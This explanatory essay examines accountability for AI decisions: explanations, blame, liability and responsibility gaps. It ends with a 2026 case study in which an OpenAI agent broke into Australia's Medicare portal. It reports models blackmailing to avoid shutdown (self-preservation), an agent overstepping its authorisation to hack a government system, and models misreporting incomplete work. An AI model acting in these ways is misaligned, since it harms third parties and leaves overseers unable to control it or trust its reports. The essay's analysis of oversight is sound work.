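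Outcomes need a separate standard because good results sometimes justify using a system that nobody can explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of an automatic landing system that has fewer accidents than human pilots. Statistics can also reveal discrimination that no single explanation would show, but an applicant can't learn from them whether her own application was refused by mistake.

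A strict rule on explanations can therefore harm people. Suppose that 10,000 people who would repay apply for loans. Underwriters wrongly refuse 7% of them and an opaque model wrongly refuses 4%. If the regulator bans the model because its explanations are poor, 300 more people will be wrongly refused. If the regulator allows the model, 400 people will be refused for reasons they may never learn. A right of appeal to a person would help some of those 400, so allowing the model with that right would probably be better than either banning it or simply allowing it.

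For low-stakes decisions, such as recommending films, Zerilli and colleagues think it may be enough to certify a system before use, much as an employer checks a qualification. For parole or medical screening, they also want regular checks of how well the decision-maker performs, whether person or machine. Given the arguments about scale and unfamiliar faults, a widely used model probably needs these checks more often than a single employee does, and again after every update.

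A regulator could also require a model to make no more mistakes than the people it replaces. But few lenders know how many mistakes their underwriters make. They could have the underwriters and the model assess the same past applications, as the insurance company did with its staff, but this would show how often they disagree rather than how often either is wrong. Nobody knows whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid, and the lender would have to lend to some of them to find out.

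## What an account settles about responsibility

A lender can meet every standard for records, reasons and results and still refuse somebody by mistake. The applicant will then want to know who is responsible, which could mean four things. She may be asking what caused the refusal, who should answer for it by explaining and justifying it to her or to a regulator, who deserves blame, or who is legally liable, meaning whom a court could punish or order to compensate her.

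### A refusal with a perfect record

Suppose a bank's agent reads an applicant's payslip, writes down an income of 30 instead of 40 and recommends refusal, and the bank follows the recommendation. The records are perfect, and they show that her employer had changed the layout of its payslips and that the agent took the figure from the wrong column. Investigators rerun the application 100 times with the right figure, and the agent recommends approval every time, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the misread income caused the refusal.

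The law requires the bank, as the lender, to answer to the applicant. If the bank rents the model from a developer, their contract may also require the developer to answer to the bank. The agent's log would be the same under a different law or contract.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Hardly anyone would blame the clerk who scanned the payslip, although she helped to cause the refusal. Perhaps a tester had found that the agent misread 2% of unfamiliar payslips, and her manager released it anyway because the bank's underwriters misread 3%. Some people would call that decision careless and others would call it sensible. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much care a bank owes its applicants.

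Liability depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the bank would owe the applicant compensation even if everyone had been careful, whereas under a negligence rule it would owe her compensation only if somebody had failed to take reasonable care. Zhao's auditor did not answer this question either, since she could establish that an email broke the firm's policy without deciding who was legally responsible for it.

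### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

The bank can answer for its agent, but it is less clear whether the agent could answer for itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) lists three requirements for accountability: the forum must be able to get information from the actor about its actions, discuss that information with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that made the king of England answer to 25 elected barons. Any four could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and the barons could use force if he refused.

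Language models partly meet the requirement for information, as they will answer any question about what they did, though not always truthfully. Developers have started to treat poor reporting as a defect. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model fell short in telling users about its work. It also fell short in staying within its task and authorisation.

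A model can also discuss its conduct, in the sense that it replies to objections. Discussion with a human witness is useful partly because she may have good reasons to stick to her account, and because people can hold her to what she said. Models do less well on both counts, since they often back down when pressed and don't carry their concessions into the next session.

The requirement for a sanction is the hardest to meet. Bovens asked only for the possibility of consequences, but Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Sanctions matter because the threat of one can compel an actor to take part, accept the forum's judgement and change. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but that prospect gives the model no incentive to answer truthfully now unless it affects the model's behaviour. It may also affect behaviour in unwelcome ways. Nguyen and colleagues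 cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues in which models with harmless business goals made threats, including blackmail, to avoid being shut down.

Kun's version of accountable AI mostly avoids this difficulty because the forum questions a responsible party, such as the developer, about the AI. That party faces the sanction, and the process ideally ends with an improved system. The remaining problem is having enough power to hold that party to account. Makers of network equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers would not buy a device that failed to connect, and drivers submit to vehicle inspections because the law requires them. Kun thinks neither market nor legal pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

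### Correcting a machine

*It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, by Masley, responds to a slide that is popular with critics of AI and seems to come from an old IBM presentation. The slide says a computer can never be held accountable, and Masley argues that this is backwards. People can't socially punish a computer, but punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and often a poor one. A company can record everything a computer does, rewrite its software, or replace it. The equivalents for an employee would include constant surveillance and brain surgery, which might work better than a reprimand but would be monstrous.

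Masley's main example is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone sees the number plate. A driverless car has cameras and carries its company's name, and bad publicity gives the company a strong incentive to improve the car.

This is a good argument about preventing harm, but a mechanic can repair faulty brakes without anyone explaining why the garage passed the car last month. The cat's owner may want such an explanation, and a chance to dispute it, even if the company has fixed the fault. The company also decides what counts as a fault. In the Waymo example, the company is the accountable party because the owner can complain to it and it has money and a reputation to lose.

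Retraining can also be an imprecise way to correct a model. OpenAI trained its models to admit failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models still wrote misleading reports after most of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. A company that says it has retrained a model should therefore have to show test results from before and after.

One commenter on Masley's essay objects that "accountable" may mean able to explain a decision, and argues that a driver's memory is at least based on thoughts she had, while an AI system would invent a plausible story unconnected to its calculations. The experiments described earlier don't fully support either claim. The better objection to Masley is that even if a machine could explain itself perfectly, someone else would still have to decide whether to apologise, pay or stop using it.

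### What a proxy actor's reasons are evidence of

Nguyen and colleagues accept that an AI system has no legal personality and therefore cannot be a real actor in Bovens's sense. They propose treating it as a "proxy actor" in an audit. The system gives reasons for its action, and the forum examines them to trace the action to the data and design choices behind it. They propose this as a method of investigation and do not claim that the system is morally to blame.

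The reasons a model gives for an action may not reflect what caused it. One reply is that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, because it cannot observe anyone's inner processes, so a model's reasons can count as an account even if the model composes them afterwards.

Although nobody can inspect a minister's thoughts, a parliament that doubts her explanation can compare it with her emails and question her staff, and it will judge her more harshly if she lied. A forum that only reads a model's reasons has not tested them in this way. It would also have to check them against the log and rerun the case with one fact changed.

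A single set of reasons is evidence that a particular model, given particular instructions, produced that text. Hundreds of sets can show which kinds of justification the model tends to produce, and comparing two configurations can show what changed that tendency. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues worked this way, which is a sensible use of their proposal.

The same experiment shows why reasons alone can't identify the person responsible. The LLaMA model gave self-interested reasons as often after cynical training as a version without that training did when instructed to be loyal. A forum that saw only the reasons would not know whether to question the people who trained the model or the people who wrote its instructions, so it would need a record of both the training and the instructions.

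An organisation that adopts a model's reasons as its own has to answer for their accuracy. If a bank copies those reasons into a refusal letter, they become the bank's statement, even though none of its staff wrote them.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

People usually deserve blame only for things they could control and foresee. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn and adapt can undermine both conditions. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises his argument that the more autonomous a machine is, the less its makers and operators can control it or predict what it will do. If it then causes harm, there may be no suitable person to hold responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

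Critics have tried to close the gap in several ways. Some regard even the most complicated algorithm as a tool, and its behaviour as the result of decisions by its designers and users. The philosopher Nyholm describes a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does, and argues that they should therefore remain responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about autonomous weapons, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly promised to take responsibility for accidents. A few writers would hold the machine itself responsible in a limited sense, but opponents reply that punishing something that can't suffer is pointless.

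Much of the disagreement is about what a person has to foresee. A dog's owner who knows it is aggressive can be to blame for letting it off the lead, even if she can't predict whom it will bite. Similarly, a developer may know that agents sometimes get around restrictions, even if he can't predict which website an agent will attack. In that case, the developer can also be to blame, and the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. If a careful developer meets a completely new kind of failure, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with some ordinary accidents. A legislature can still decide who must answer for the harm and who must pay.

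Better records make it easier to test the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the failure, though they don't give anyone more control over the system. Dated test results, staff warnings and approvals show what the developer knew before the failure and who decided to go ahead. They can also show that the developer did not know, which may clear it of blame.

### When the nearest person gets the blame

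Investigators can make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, although years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

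A bank employee who approves an agent's recommendations could be in the same position. Suppose she has to approve 400 a day, and one of them is the refusal based on the misread payslip. Her name is next to the approval in the log, so a careless investigator would examine only her role.

More detailed records could make this worse. They could show that she spent nine seconds on the application, which looks bad unless they also show that her quota of 400 applications in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, before breaks. An audit trail that includes the manager's decision to set that quota, and any complaint she made about it, would give a fairer picture. Whoever designs the records therefore has some influence over who gets the blame.

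### Whether explanations draw blame away from people

Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could shift blame away from the people responsible for an AI system. Researchers often build explanation software to help trace a decision back to those people, but a system that gives reasons may look like someone who acts for reasons. The argument draws on the philosopher Scanlon, who treats blame as a response to a person's reasons for acting. If a model explains that it refused an applicant because of her neighbourhood, people may become angry with the model and pay less attention to the company that built it.

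Explanations might also shift blame onto the person affected. A letter that tells an applicant she would have qualified with one fewer missed payment implies that she had control over the result, though she may have had none if, for example, the missed payment was her bank's mistake. Lima and colleagues add that designers could exploit both effects to escape responsibility. They recommend models that people can read directly, and strict regulation of developers.

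The evidence that people blame machines is fairly good. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which participants blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions, and others with similar results in medicine and driving. But these experiments show only that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems explain themselves, not that explanations increase the blame, which is the claim that matters here.

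Three of the same researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, later tested that part in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Across three studies with 1,153 participants in total, they found that whether an AI system was explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People's willingness to blame a machine depended mainly on whether they thought blame was a suitable response to it.

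This result is strong evidence against the original worry, though it doesn't show what would happen if a fluent language model defended itself at length to an angry customer. People can also blame a model more without blaming its developer less. The argument about the applicant still seems plausible, because it depends on the wording companies choose for their letters.

### The Medicare portal

A real case from 2026 tests most of these distinctions. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, which a minister released in November, are the basis for the timeline in Information Age's *Inside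 OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff document the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
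| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Nobody at OpenAI found the breach for almost two months, though the company was later able to reconstruct it from its own records. It then chose to wait about four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia, and the notification still depended on someone at the agency reading the email.

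The records mostly settle what caused the incident. OpenAI explained by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and had read internal files and created a small test file. Services Australia staff then checked their own logs to see whether the agent had done anything more. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with a second record. The weakness in the agency's own portal was also a cause.

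It is still unclear whether the agent took credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved but does not explain the discrepancy. The article is a brief secondary report, so it may be wrong. If it is right, the first account of the breach that the victim received omitted something the victim urgently needed to know.

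### Who answered for the agent

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The agent was not called to give evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon opened with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough".

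Members of parliament asked why OpenAI had waited. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had therefore approached technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

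These answers meet two of Kun's requirements, since the forum received information and could discuss it. They do not solve the problem of many hands, because "people" does not identify who decided to wait or who could have overruled them. Kwon also described the kind of corrections Masley has in mind. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. The company had recently told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

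The government was a forum for OpenAI's account, but it was also an actor that had to answer to parliament for its own conduct. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the message to the prime minister's office. During that time, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. The public learned this only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents.

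### Blame without charges

The reaction gives little support to the idea that a machine will draw blame away from its makers. Officials called the agent "rogue", yet most of the anger was at OpenAI. This is weak evidence, though, because the agent gave no public account of its actions.

Liability is much less clear. Information Age ran the headline *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that no investigation had begun because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law but cites no ruling. When reporters asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges, he did not answer directly.

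On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It has not released the full report, apparently for reasons of national security. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules or failing to report incidents quickly. One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that it had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

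Such an offence would largely close the responsibility gap in law, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended or predicted the particular attack. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". Edison notes that the government has not yet defined how much a company must have known or how careless it must have been. The government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

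Compulsory reporting would address the most obvious failure in the case. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese announced the duty as settled, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, which makes sense because a company that expects punishment for every honest report has a reason to delay or say less.

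If a similar case came to court under a "failure to prevent" law, the record of the agent's run would show what the company had failed to prevent. The court would still have to decide whether the company had taken reasonable steps beforehand. To do that, it would need the company's earlier test results, any warnings from staff, and the name of whoever approved running an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards.
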